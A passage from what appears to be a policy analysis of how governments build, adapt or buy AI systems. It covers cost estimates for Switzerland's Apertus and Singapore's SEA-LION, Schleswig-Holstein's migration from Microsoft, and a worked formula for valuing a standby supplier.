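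Under the framework, a government compares the routes on seven criteria: sovereignty, security, cost, economic development, available resources, fit with national language and law, and how quickly prices and capabilities are changing. The criteria have no weights, so two ministers could apply the framework honestly and reach opposite answers. Its best feature may be the advice to set triggers for reconsidering the choice, such as a supplier's price rise or a big improvement in open models. A government that buys today can also spend modestly on pilots and its own tests so that it could build later.

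Switzerland's Apertus is a good test of the last route. Public institutions trained it from scratch, and its largest version has 70 billion parameters. Some people worked on both the framework and Apertus, so they know the details but are not neutral about the result.

Apertus does very well on sovereignty because the Swiss chose the training data, relied only on public sources, and published the whole system. They also had an unusual advantage in resources, having just opened Alps, a publicly funded supercomputer with 11,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Lu and colleagues say its launch triggered the decision to build Apertus, so a country without such a machine would face a different choice.

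Lu and colleagues report that training Apertus took about 6 million chip-hours, but they give no total cost. Two other developers they list, DeepSeek and the team behind Olmo, reported costs that work out to about $2 per chip-hour. At that rate, the final training run for Apertus would have cost about $12 million. The research group Epoch AI estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run, which would put the total between $14 million and $48 million. The chips used for Apertus were newer and probably more expensive, and these estimates exclude salaries, data work and the next version.

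A rich country could afford a sum like that. The framework's rule of thumb, which is to look at the market value of companies that have built comparable models, would suggest a far larger budget. For a frontier model, that could mean Anthropic's $380 billion valuation of February 2026, which Grogan reports. But a company's market value reflects the profits investors expect, so it is a poor guide to what a ministry would have to spend.

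Apertus was meant to stay "within striking distance" of the best open models on standard tests and to do better in neglected languages. Lu and colleagues say it reached leading performance in many individual languages. But the best open models trail the commercial ones, and Switzerland doesn't require its offices to use Apertus. The project shows that a small country can build a respectable public model. It has made the Swiss government less dependent only to the extent that offices have replaced commercial products with it, and nobody appears to have published how many have.

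Singapore's first SEA-LION models, built for the languages of Southeast Asia, were also trained from scratch, partly because the licence for Meta's first Llama model ruled out commercial use. Once better licences appeared, the team adapted open models instead. Adapting one 70-billion-parameter model took about 76,000 chip-hours, roughly an eightieth of what training Apertus took. The team later chose a smaller model of 27 billion parameters because users in the region found large ones too expensive to run.

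For most governments, adapting an open model looks like the better option. They can keep the model they have, though they depend on someone else to publish the next one. Building a system doesn't guarantee quality. Lu and colleagues mention a legal chatbot that New York City built for more than $600,000 and shut down after it gave unreliable advice. They call it internally developed, though the city used Microsoft's AI services. The Open Contracting Partnership expects even large, capable governments to mix building, buying and customising.

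### Schleswig-Holstein leaves Microsoft

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has tried to leave a dominant supplier altogether. In April 2024 its government decided to move about 30,000 computers from Microsoft Office to LibreOffice, a free open-source alternative. It also replaced Microsoft's email system, and by October 2025 it had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes, with over 100 million emails and calendar entries.

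In December 2025 the state's digital ministry said it would save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and spend a one-off €9 million that year on the conversion and further development. On those figures, the savings would cover the spending in about seven months. The ministry also said that nearly 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration had made the change. The rest still needed Microsoft Office because specialised programs relied on it.

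The email move led to complaints of outages and delays from employees, including people in the courts, and the digital minister, Dirk Schrödter, apologised to them. Kianusch Stender, an opposition politician, said that far fewer than 80% of employees could work properly with the new software.

The ministry's figures leave out lost working time, which could be the largest cost. If 30,000 people each lost ten hours and an hour costs €50, the loss would be €15 million, as much as the first year's saving. But the loss would occur only once, while the licence saving recurs every year.

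The state has shown that a government can leave Microsoft's office software if it accepts a few years of work and some angry employees. This is only indirect evidence about AI, because documents and emails have standard formats that other programs can read, while a platform that combines a health service's records has no equally simple substitute. The last 20% of workplaces to migrate are probably a better guide to replacing such a platform than the first 80%.

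### What a standby supplier is worth

Most governments will not go as far as Schleswig-Holstein. They could keep their main supplier and pay to have another one ready. This is a form of insurance, and it is worth buying if

C < p × L

where C is the yearly cost of the standby, p is the chance in any year that the government must leave its main supplier, and L is the loss that the standby would avoid.

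Suppose that losing an AI system costs a department $20 million a month, and that replacing it takes seven months, about as long as the Pentagon took to replace Claude. The department would lose $140 million. A standby system that cut the replacement time to one month would reduce the loss to $20 million, saving $120 million. If the chance of a forced exit is 5% a year, the department should pay up to 5% of $120 million, or $6 million a year, for the standby. Ten engineers would cost half of that, leaving $3 million for a second licence, its security approval and a yearly rehearsal of the switch.

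The result depends heavily on p, the yearly chance of losing the main supplier, which nobody knows. Maven lost two important AI suppliers in about nine years, or roughly 20% a year, but it is famous partly because of its disputes with them, so that rate may be higher than is typical. The result also depends on whether the standby would still be available after the event that removed the main supplier.

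| Yearly chance of a forced exit | Most worth paying if the standby always works | If it works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.2 million | $0.6 million |
| 5% | $6 million | $3 million |
| 20% | $24 million | $12 million |

The right-hand column describes a standby supplier that some of the same events would knock out along with the main one. If half of all forced exits would come from a cloud failure or a foreign government's order that hit both companies, the standby is worth half as much as an independent one. A European ministry with two American suppliers might be in this position.

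A standby can also save money when nothing goes wrong. Bright and colleagues report that the US Department of Agriculture paid $112 million more for Microsoft Office than Google's product would have cost, to avoid even higher switching costs. The decision may have been sensible, but it shows how much extra a buyer can pay when switching is expensive. If having an alternative ready lowers a department's annual bill by $2 million, the most it should pay for the standby in the example rises from $6 million to $8 million.

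The harder it is to switch suppliers, the more a standby costs and the larger the loss it would avoid. A standby for a model behind a common interface is cheap but avoids only a small loss, while one for a cloud or data platform would avoid a large loss but may mean building much of the system twice. A department that can't afford a full second platform could still keep tested exports of its data and a simpler system for the most urgent tasks. For a hospital or an emergency service, the department may also want to spend more than the formula allows, because some of the losses are not financial.

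### The cost in time

The usual objection to safeguards is that each one slows adoption, and the example supports it. If the system is worth $20 million a month, delaying its launch by two months to arrange a standby costs $40 million, more than six years of the $6 million annual benefit. Only a much higher risk of losing the supplier would justify waiting.

A department can start with one supplier and qualify another while people are using the system. But the terms on data export, documentation and help with leaving have to be in the first contract, because the buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs. Adding them need not take long if the wording already exists. GSA reused terms from earlier purchases for USAi, according to GAO, and still offered agencies a quick way to get chatbots. OMB tells agencies to spend time on a purchase in proportion to its complexity and risk, so a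 drafting tool for a press office should need much less scrutiny than a system that helps decide benefits.

Hegseth's November 2025 reforms aim for both speed and a choice of suppliers. Bright and colleagues report that the reforms will link the pay of officials in charge of groups of weapons programmes to competition as well as to fast delivery and results. They argue that lock-in itself causes delay, because a buyer that can't change suppliers has to wait for its own to catch up. This is right over several years, but it won't help an official who has to deliver something in six months.

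Some safeguards, such as properly testing a targeting system before soldiers use it, take time that can't be recovered later. In that case the delay is intended. For most other purchases, the greater danger is that a department launches with one supplier, intends to find a second, and never does. A contract can guard against this by setting a date for the first rehearsal with another supplier and reserving money for it. The NHS had a break clause in its Palantir contract but no successor in preparation.
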